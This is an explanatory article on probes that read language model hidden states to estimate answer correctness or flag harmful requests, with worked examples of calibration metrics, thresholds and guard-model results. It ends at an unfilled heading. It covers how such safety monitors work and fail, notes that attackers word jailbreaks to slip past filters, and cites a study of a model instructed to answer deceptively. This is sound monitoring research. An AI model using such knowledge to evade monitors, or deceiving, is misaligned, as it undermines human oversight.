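# Uncertainty and harm probes on language model hidden states: calibration, baselines and failures

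## What a probe is and what it is asked to predict

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates some property of the text the model is processing. The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. An uncertainty probe estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, or will be correct once the model has written it. A harm probe scores how likely a request, a response or part of a conversation is to be harmful under a stated policy. Google already runs harm probes in production on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them.

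In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe on image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer, which takes a reading without disturbing what it measures. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question, using 30 sampled answers per question as evidence. They retrained the entire model along with the added predictor, so their method was a forerunner of the uncertainty probe rather than an example of one.

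### From hidden state to decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,600 hidden states. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. At the end, an output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. A probe takes a hidden state from a chosen layer of the same forward pass and produces a reading separate from the model's ordinary answer, which comes from the output layer, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes for its own experiments.

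A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a logit z, converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 becoming 0.5.

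If a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and an uncertainty probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and b = 0.2, the logit is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. The sigmoid of 0.9 is about 0.71, so the probe estimates a 71% chance that the answer is correct. A system that shows users every answer scoring above 0.5 would show this one. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would withhold it, even though the hidden state and the probe are the same.

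### How a probe learns

Training means finding w and b. The developer runs labelled examples through the language model, saves the hidden states, and marks each example 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). Kramár and colleagues save them from a single layer near the middle of the model. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −ln(p) for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. The penalty for a mistake grows with the probe's confidence. In the example above, the penalty is −ln(0.71), or 0.34, if the answer was correct, and −ln(0.29), or 1.24, if it was wrong.

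Each adjustment adds a small multiple of (y − p)·h to w, where y is the label, and the same multiple of (y − p) to b. With a step size of 0.1 and a correct answer, one adjustment raises the logit in the example from 0.90 to 1.08 and the probability from 0.71 to 0.75. The optimiser repeats this over all the examples until the total penalty stops falling. For a linear probe the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

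A low penalty on the training examples is very weak evidence that a probe will work on new ones. A linear probe with 2,560 weights and 355 training examples can almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random. Developers therefore split their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for making choices such as which layer to use, and a test set, used for neither, on which they measure performance once. *LUMOS* (2026), which tests what models retain from their training data, chooses the layer in the usual way, by fitting one probe per layer and keeping the one that does best on the development set (another name for the validation set).

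In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The labels came from running the finished code against unit tests, which 40.1% of first attempts passed. Choosing the layer that scored best on the test tasks would have inflated the result, so Di Cicco chose among the top eight layers by cross-validation (repeated small train-and-validate splits) within the training portion. Di Cicco repeated the whole procedure over 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50.

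On unseen tasks the probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so some of the probe's signal could have come from long prompts being harder. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state, the probe still scored 0.842, which rules out that linear effect as the main explanation. Other surface cues, such as the topic of the task, could still explain the score, and the experiment covers only one model.

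Choosing a layer can cause subtle leakage. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines that see only the prompt, and warns that this slightly favours the probe even when the hidden states hold no signal. A lead of one or two points may therefore not be evidence of a signal.

### Is it correct, and is it harmful?

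Both kinds of probe use the same formula, but their labels come from very different sources. Correctness can be checked against something outside the model, such as unit tests for code. For factual questions, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare each answer with a known one. Kazei had the model under study grade its own answers against the references, then checked the grades with a second system that could search the web. The two sets of grades agreed substantially, though the second system was stricter. Whichever grader is used, the labels apply only to the model that gave the answers. Llama may get a question wrong that Qwen answers correctly, so a probe for Llama needs labels based on Llama's answers.

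Harm labels can't be checked against an answer key, so somebody has to write a policy and apply it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) used Anthropic's Claude models to generate about 70,000 prompts from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted content. At Google, cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and the hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. If the policy changes, a negative example can become positive even though its text and hidden states are the same. Labels can also be coarse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one label covers an entire exchange between user and assistant, but the probe has to produce a score at every token as the response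 is generated.

The base rate, meaning the share of positive cases, differs even more. Correct answers are common, but their share depends heavily on what people ask. In Kazei's 784 questions, the model got 30.0% right overall, with 47.3% right on events before its training data ended and 19.5% on later ones. Harmful requests are rare. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on an even split of harmful and harmless prompts but assumed that harmful ones make up a negligible fraction of real traffic.

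When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a probe flags can be harmless even if its error rate is low. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a probe catches all 100 while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1,100 requests, of which about ten in eleven are harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited where the company could deploy it. Their newer system, which combines probes with language model classifiers, flagged 0.05%. A single miss may be far worse than a single false alarm, since the system targets help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With an uncertainty probe, the two errors are usually closer in severity. Either a user trusts a wrong answer or the system withholds a right one, and both errors matter more when the question is about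 a drug dose than when it is about a film.

A high score from an uncertainty probe lets an answer through, while a high score from a harm probe triggers a block.

### Ranking, stating a probability, triggering an action

A score can put cases in order, state a probability, or trigger an action when it crosses a threshold. A probe may do one of these well and another badly. Here are ten answers with scores from an imaginary uncertainty probe:

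| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

If the system accepts every answer that scores above 0.65, it accepts four, and three of them are correct. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases above the threshold, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases above it, here 1 of 6, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the true-positive rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 50%. Plotting the first rate against the second at every threshold gives the ROC curve, which Google's *ROC and AUC* describes as a visual representation of performance across all thresholds.

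AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. For example, four correct and six wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answers at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all six wrong ones, the one at 0.70 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The correct answer scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

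Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the average stated probability drops from 0.545, which was too high given that 40% of the answers are correct, to about 0.27, which is too low. A system with its threshold still at 0.65 now accepts nothing. This is why Kadavath and colleagues call AUROC indifferent to calibration, the property that among cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out positive.

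AUROC can also mislead when a probe is used to decide on actions. It averages over all false-positive rates, while a harm probe operates at extremely low ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at those rates and use a version that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

### Why look inside at all

One reason to use a probe is that it needs little extra computation. The language model computes its hidden states anyway, so a linear probe only has to multiply each number in them by a weight and add up the results. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the added computation at about 0.1% of the main model's, though this figure is illustrative because the real architecture is confidential. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25%.

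The other reason is that hidden states may contain information that never appears in the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who someone's spouse is. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and measured how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe beat every score based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples.

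Part of that gap may come from training, because the probe had labelled data and the output scores had none. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) also trained the side without hidden states. They combined the prompt, the answer text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples into one predictor of errors, then added hidden states. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on recalling cybersecurity identifiers, where the combined predictor was already close to perfect, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. These gains are much smaller than the performance of hidden states on their own would suggest.

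### Decodable is not the same as used

If a probe can predict a property from hidden states, the property is decodable, but the language model may not use that information to produce its output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, explains that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so the probe can reveal only a correlation between hidden states and the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state may also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

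A probe that reliably flags wrong answers may be enough for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe detects, provided the correlation holds on new data. Testing the stronger claim that a model "knows" it is wrong requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the model's behavior.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features, to list the 100 features the probe weighted most and the 100 the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing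 random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, with shared features flipping 12% of the answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer states changed the model's prediction even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state does not affect the model's prediction.

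*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives direct evidence that at least one model, Gemma 3 27B, uses a signal of its own confidence. The researchers took the difference between hidden states from high-confidence and low-confidence trials and added it to the model's activations as it worked. Pushing towards low confidence made the model decline to answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% when pushing towards high confidence. However, the difference was based on the model's confidence in its options, whereas an uncertainty probe has to predict whether the model's answers are right.

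## What it means for a score to be calibrated

A calibrated score matches a frequency. If an uncertainty probe is calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, 30% of the answers it scores at 0.3 are correct, and the same goes for every other score it produces. With s for the score and y for the outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative), the condition is

P(y = 1 | s = p) = p, for every p

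The vertical bar means "among the cases where". Calibration depends on both the probe and the population it is applied to, so a probe can be calibrated on exam questions but not on questions from real users, even if its weights stay the same.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the condition to a classifier's confidence in the class it chose. This version and the first can give different results. Suppose a harm probe gives 0.9 to 100 requests, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.1 to another 100, of which none are. As a probability of harm, each score is 0.1 too high. But the probe labels the first hundred harmful and the second hundred harmless, with 90% confidence each time, and 180 of the 200 labels are right, which is also 90%. The probe is perfectly calibrated under Guo and colleagues' version, because its overconfidence on the first group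 cancels its underconfidence on the second. Anyone who wants to use the score as a probability of harm needs the first version.

### Measuring the gap

A probe rarely produces exactly the same score twice, so nobody can look up what happened to all the answers at exactly 0.8. Guo and colleagues sort the scores into bins instead and compare two averages in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between them:

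ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share positive in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. The ten imaginary answers that had an AUROC of 0.83 in the previous section look like this in five bins:

| Bin | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Mean score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | none | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
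| 0.4 to 0.6 | none | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.90, 0.95 | none | 0.925 | 1 | 0.075 |

Each bin holds a fifth of the answers, so the ECE is 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.075) = 0.235.

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the mean score in each bin. A calibrated score follows the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. Guo and colleagues point out that the basic diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few answers. Newer diagrams include this information. Those in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) show a smooth curve whose thickness varies with the number of cases, and a cross at the average confidence and average accuracy.

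ECE depends heavily on the number of bins. For the same ten answers, it is 0.145 with two bins and 0.355 with ten, where each answer has its own bin. A single answer is either right or wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated score leaves a gap in its bin. For a score of p, the expected gap is 2p(1 − p), which averages 0.34 over these ten scores, so chance alone could explain nearly all of the 0.355.

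Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that if developers keep narrowing the bins as they collect more data, so that the number of cases per bin stays limited, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a perfectly calibrated score never falls to zero. Wider bins average out the noise but also hide real errors, since a score that is too high at 0.62 and too low at 0.78 can look calibrated in a bin that contains both. An analyst can also choose bins that give a flattering result, on purpose or by accident. A difference of 0.02 in ECE between two papers is hard to interpret unless both report their bins and sample sizes.

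### What smooth ECE repairs, and what the Kuiper statistic offers instead

ECE can also change sharply when scores barely change, and more data doesn't fix this. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and a probe gives every answer 0.5, so the ECE is 0. Now suppose the probe instead gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.49. The answers at 0.51 are all correct and those at 0.49 are all wrong, so the ECE jumps to 0.49, even though each score moved by only 0.01. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) gives a less extreme example, in which moving scores by at most 0.05 raised a 20-bin ECE from 0.06 to 0.31.

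Their smooth ECE hardly changed. It replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point t between 0 and 1, it averages the errors y − s of all the cases, giving the most weight to cases with scores near t. The weights follow a bell curve K of width σ:

smECE(σ) = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, s_i) · (y_i − s_i)| dt

A wider bell curve lets more positive and negative errors cancel, so smECE(σ) falls or stays level as σ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran report the value at the one width where smECE(σ) equals σ, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a width. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, this value is about 0.06, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that another metric has the same name but uses a fixed width of 0.01, so two "smooth ECE" figures may not be comparable.

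Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which uses neither bins nor a bell curve. It starts by sorting the cases from the lowest score to the highest and keeping a running total of the errors:

C_k = (1/n) · Σ (y_j − s_j), summed over the first k cases, with C_0 = 0

Kuiper = (highest C_k) − (lowest C_k)

For the ten answers, the running total never rises above 0 and reaches its lowest point, −0.160, after the answer at 0.80. The Kuiper statistic is therefore 0.160. It equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of scores, here the range from 0.50 to 0.80.

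A major advantage of the Kuiper statistic is that its expected size by chance is known. For a perfectly calibrated score on a reasonably large sample, it averages about 1.6 times √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n. The formula is only rough for ten answers, but it gives 0.21, more than the 0.160 observed. The ten answers are therefore not evidence of miscalibration, even though their average score is 0.545 and only 40% are correct. With 1,000 answers and a similar spread of scores, the value expected by chance would be only about 0.02.

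However, the Kuiper statistic also jumps, from almost 0 to 0.245, when the scores move from 0.5 to 0.49 and 0.51. Błasiok and Nakkiran object to this kind of behavior when they say that cumulative methods do not reliably track how far the scores are from being calibrated. Smooth ECE is the better choice if tiny changes in scores shouldn't matter, while the Kuiper statistic makes it easier to tell real miscalibration from noise.

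Some papers also change the formula. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) multiply each error by its score before adding it to the total, because they care most about high-confidence cases. On the ten answers, this lowers the statistic from 0.160 to 0.104.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (s_i − y_i)²

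The squared difference is 0.0025 for the correct answer scored at 0.95 and 0.64 for the wrong answer scored at 0.80. The squared differences for all ten answers add up to 1.85, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.185. Giving every answer 0.4, the fraction that were correct, would result in a worse Brier score of 0.24.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards a probe for separating positive cases from negative ones. Among cases with the same score s, of which a fraction f are positive, the average squared difference is

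(s − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is miscalibration and is zero when s = f. The second is small only if nearly all the cases with that score are positive or nearly all are negative. A probe can lower its Brier score by reducing either term, so you can't tell from the Brier score alone which term is making it high. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration with sharpness, which corresponds to the second term. The paper's smooth ECE plots left out sharpness, which made it much harder to compare two ways of correcting a classifier's scores.

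### Recalibration

In principle, training should already produce calibrated probabilities, because expected cross-entropy and the expected Brier score, which Radharapu and colleagues use to train their probes, are both lowest when a classifier outputs the true probabilities. In practice, a flexible classifier can fit its training examples too closely. Guo and colleagues explain that a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. During part of the training of one of their image classifiers, test error fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the test images got worse. A linear probe that separates its training data perfectly risks the same overconfidence, because it can keep pushing every score towards 0 or 1.

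Recalibration leaves the probe alone and fits a function that converts its scores to better probabilities, using labelled examples that played no part in training. Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a single number T:

p' = sigmoid(z / T)

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The probe in the previous section's worked example had a logit of 0.9 and a probability of 0.71, which T = 2 would lower to 0.61. But a score of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't help a probe whose scores are too high across the board. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant:

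p' = sigmoid(a·z + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, a probability of 0.71 falls to 0.54, and one of 0.5 falls to 0.43. The developer chooses a and b, or T, to minimise cross-entropy on the held-out examples.

Isotonic regression fits a step function to the outcomes without assuming a formula. It picks the function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as the score rises. Fitted to the ten answers, it turns scores of 0.10 to 0.30 into 0, scores of 0.40 to 0.60 into 1/3, 0.70 and 0.80 into 1/2, and the top two scores into 1. The ECE on those ten answers is now exactly 0, but the fitting method guarantees this, so it isn't evidence of calibration on new answers. The example also shows why isotonic regression needs plenty of data, since two correct answers were enough for it to assign a probability of 1 to every future answer that scores above 0.90.

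Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive a) leave AUROC unchanged, as halving every score did in the previous section, because a function that always increases never reverses or ties two different scores. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair either, but its flat steps create ties, which count as half a win. On the ten answers, the ties raise AUROC from 20/24 to 21.5/24, or from 0.83 to 0.90. The steps were fitted to these answers, so on new data the ties can lower AUROC instead.

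All of these methods assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases the probe will be used on. Guo and colleagues state this assumption for their own experiments.

### Calibrated but useless

Recalibration can't supply information that the score lacks. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly, an estimator that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A second estimator that gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one separates them perfectly. Yet each of its scores is off by 0.25, so its ECE is 0.25, which is worse than the first estimator's even though the second is more useful.

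Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use these two estimators in *The ACUTE Protocol* to argue for a new measure, expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO). EURO measures how good a system's decisions are when it uses the scores to trust some answers and withhold others.

Suppose trusting a correct answer, rather than withholding it, is worth A, and withholding a wrong answer, rather than trusting it, is worth B. If an answer has probability p of being correct, trusting it has the higher expected value when p·A > (1 − p)·B. This rearranges to p > u, where

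u = B / (A + B)

So u measures how much is at stake in wrong answers and is also the best threshold. It might be 0.2 for suggesting a film and 0.95 for a drug dose. EURO adds up the value of the correct decisions and divides by what an oracle, an imaginary estimator that is always right, would earn:

EURO(u) = [(1 − u)·TP + u·TN] / [(1 − u)·C + u·W]

TP is the number of the C correct answers that the system trusts, and TN is the number of the W wrong answers that it withholds. The result is between 0 and 1. Plotting it for every u from 0 to 1 and taking the area under the curve gives a single number.

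With 50% accuracy, C equals W and the formula reduces to (1 − u) times the share of correct answers trusted plus u times the share of wrong answers withheld. If the score is always 0.5, the system trusts every answer when u is below 0.5, and the formula gives 1 − u. Otherwise it withholds every answer, and the formula gives u. Each half of the range of u contributes 0.375 to the area, for a total of 0.75.

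For the estimator with scores of 0.75 and 0.25, there are three ranges:

- When u is below 0.25, the system trusts everything and earns 1 − u, which adds 0.21875 to the area.
- When u is at least 0.25 but below 0.75, it trusts exactly the correct answers and earns 1, which adds 0.5.
- When u is 0.75 or more, it withholds everything and earns u, which adds another 0.21875.

The area is 0.9375, or about 0.94.

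| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Area under EURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.94 |

The Brier score and AUROC also rank the second estimator above the constant one, but EURO accounts for the stakes as well. The second estimator's EURO is a perfect 1 at u = 0.5, but only 0.9 at u = 0.9, because none of its scores is high enough to trust. Recalibration would fix this by moving 0.75 to almost 1 and 0.25 to almost 0. It can't do the same for the constant estimator, because no function can map a single score to two different values.

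An area of 0.75 may seem high for a useless estimator, and the figure changes with the base rate. On a task with 90% accuracy, always answering 0.9 gives an area of about 0.86. An estimator's area is therefore hard to interpret without the area for a constant prediction on the same task. Subramani and colleagues report both for a test of whether models call software tools correctly. Always predicting the base rate had a smooth ECE of 0.001 and an area of 0.777, while one of their estimators based on hidden states had a worse smooth ECE, 0.05, but a better area, 0.873.

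### A threshold set to a target false-positive rate

In papers on harm probes, "calibrated" often refers to a threshold rather than a probability. Developers score a large sample of harmless requests and set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of them, such as 0.1%, scores above it. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it works as well on raw logits as on probabilities.

A probe can have a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate without being calibrated. If we square every score and the threshold, the probe flags the same requests, so its false-positive rate is still 0.1%. But a score of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25, so if the scores were calibrated before, they no longer are.

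A calibrated probe can also miss a false-positive target. For example, a probe might score 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, giving 0.9 to 900 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, and 0.1 to the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the requests scored 0.9 are harmful, as are 10% of those scored 0.1. But a threshold of 0.5 flags 10% of harmless requests, a hundred times the target of 0.1%. Because the probe gives only two scores, no threshold meets the target unless it flags nothing.

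Different changes in incoming requests affect a probe's calibration and its false-positive rate. If harmful requests become rarer but otherwise stay the same, the predicted probabilities become too high, while the false-positive rate doesn't change. If more security students start asking harmless questions that resemble attacks, the false-positive rate can rise sharply.

### Conformal thresholds

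Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a guarantee about errors. In the standard version, the developer gives each of n validation cases an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the probe assigned to the true label. The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the highest error rate the developer will accept. For a new case, the method keeps every label whose error score is at or below the threshold. The true label is among them with probability at least 1 − α.

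With 99 validation cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error score. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the validation cases and the new one is equally likely, then the new case's error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The argument depends on exchangeability, but it doesn't require a good probe or accurate probabilities. With a poor probe, the threshold is so loose that the method keeps many labels.

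The same reasoning applies to false positives if the developer sets the threshold using only harmless examples. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 of them, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and any one sample of 999 has about a 5% chance of giving a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 0.3%.

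Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used ideas from conformal prediction to decide when to act on a probe. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before answering, and trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict the model's answer. When the probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. Across 27 text classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4%.

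However, their experiments departed from the standard rule by using the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on validation data were right. The standard guarantee covers all new cases together, whereas this 90% covers only the cases where the probe is confident. Picking the lowest threshold that passes also favours thresholds that passed by luck. The 90% is better understood as a target than as a guarantee, and the probes did not always meet it. When they predicted whether the model would answer or refuse, more than 90% of their confident predictions were right on all three datasets. When they predicted whether the model would follow a required JSON format, the figure fell as low as 84%.

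Ashok and May also trained and adjusted probes on some datasets and used them on others, where exchangeability fails. The savings rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3% on average, whereas it rose slightly on average when the data matched. The problem is harder for harm probes, because people trying to get past a filter deliberately write requests that differ from the validation data.

### When the base rate changes

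If a harm probe is trained on an even split of harmful and harmless examples, its scores will be far too high when read as probabilities on traffic where harmful requests are rare. If only the share of harmful requests differs between the training data and the traffic, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a request with hidden state h, Bayes' rule says

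odds of harm given h = [P(h | harmful) / P(h | harmless)] × odds of harm in the population

The ratio in brackets measures how much more often this hidden state occurs with harmful requests than with harmless ones. It doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are, so only the last factor differs between training and use. Dividing one version of the equation by the other removes the ratio, and taking logarithms gives

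logit p' = logit p + logit(new rate) − logit(old rate)

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives a request a score of 0.9, but only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in actual use. The base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.001, so its logit falls from 0 to −6.91. Adding this change to the score's logit of 2.20 gives −4.71, which is a probability of about 0.009. A request would need an original score of 0.999 to have a 50% chance of being harmful.

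The correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and a known b. It changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking of requests, so AUROC and the requests flagged at a fixed false-positive rate stay the same.

The formula also works for uncertainty probes. In Kazei's experiment, the model's accuracy fell from 47.3% on events before its training data ended to 19.5% on later ones, so a score of 0.70 from a probe calibrated on the earlier events would become 0.39 on the later ones. The formula corrects only for the change in how common correct and wrong answers are. It assumes that correct answers produce the same mix of hidden states for later events as for earlier ones, and that wrong answers do too. That is doubtful, since a model that never saw an event may err differently from one that misremembers it.

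Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model acting as a judge had picked the better of two responses. For one judge, a fine-tuned Llama 8B, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.069 on test data from the same source as its training data to 0.190 on RewardBench, an easier test on which judges are right more often. The ECE of the judge's verbalised confidence, the probability it wrote down when asked how sure it was, fell from 0.213 to 0.007. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe was underconfident on the easier test, while the judge's usual overconfidence happened to match its high accuracy there. A low ECE on one easy dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method is calibrated in general.

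Rare harm also limits precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful. With r for the base rate,

precision = r·TPR / [r·TPR + (1 − r)·FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the previous section's example, with 1 harmful request in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision was about 9% even though the probe caught every harmful request. If it catches only 90% of them, precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%. To make half of the flags correct at the same recall (another name for the true-positive rate), the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 1 harmless request in 11,000. Recalibration can't change any of this at a fixed threshold on the ranking, because it doesn't change which requests are above the threshold.

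### How well calibrated are guard models?

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. Guard models are language models that label a request or response safe or unsafe, so the results are not measurements of harm probes. The researchers rescaled each model's probabilities for the two label words to add up to 1, then computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of its confidence in the label it chose.

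Every model was poorly calibrated on average. On requests, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama-Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier based on Llama. On one benchmark the researchers examined in detail, most predictions from WildGuard and two versions of Llama-Guard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, far more than their accuracy justified.

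Calibration varies widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests. Part of that gap may come from the base rate. A guard model with accurate probabilities for ordinary traffic would rate many ambiguous requests as probably safe, and all of those ratings would be wrong on a benchmark made up of harmful requests. But confidence near 100% in a wrong label is a serious fault on any benchmark. Base rates also don't explain why, given a request containing only a single space, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5% and one of the Aegis-Guard models put it at 29.4%.

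The difference between accuracy and calibration was especially clear on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. WildGuard identified them with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, the best of the models tested, but its ECE was 34.9%. Calibration on responses also depended on which model had written them. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar, another open model.

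Liu and colleagues then tried recalibration. They had no held-out data for most of the benchmarks, so they fitted the temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and used that temperature for every benchmark. This lowered Llama-Guard's average ECE on requests only slightly, from 28.5% to 26.3%, and raised MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the model gives the same label when the text is only a space. On requests, this helped most of the guard models but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it raised the Llama-based HarmBench classifier's average ECE from 28.0% to 38.4%.

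## What a probe should be compared with

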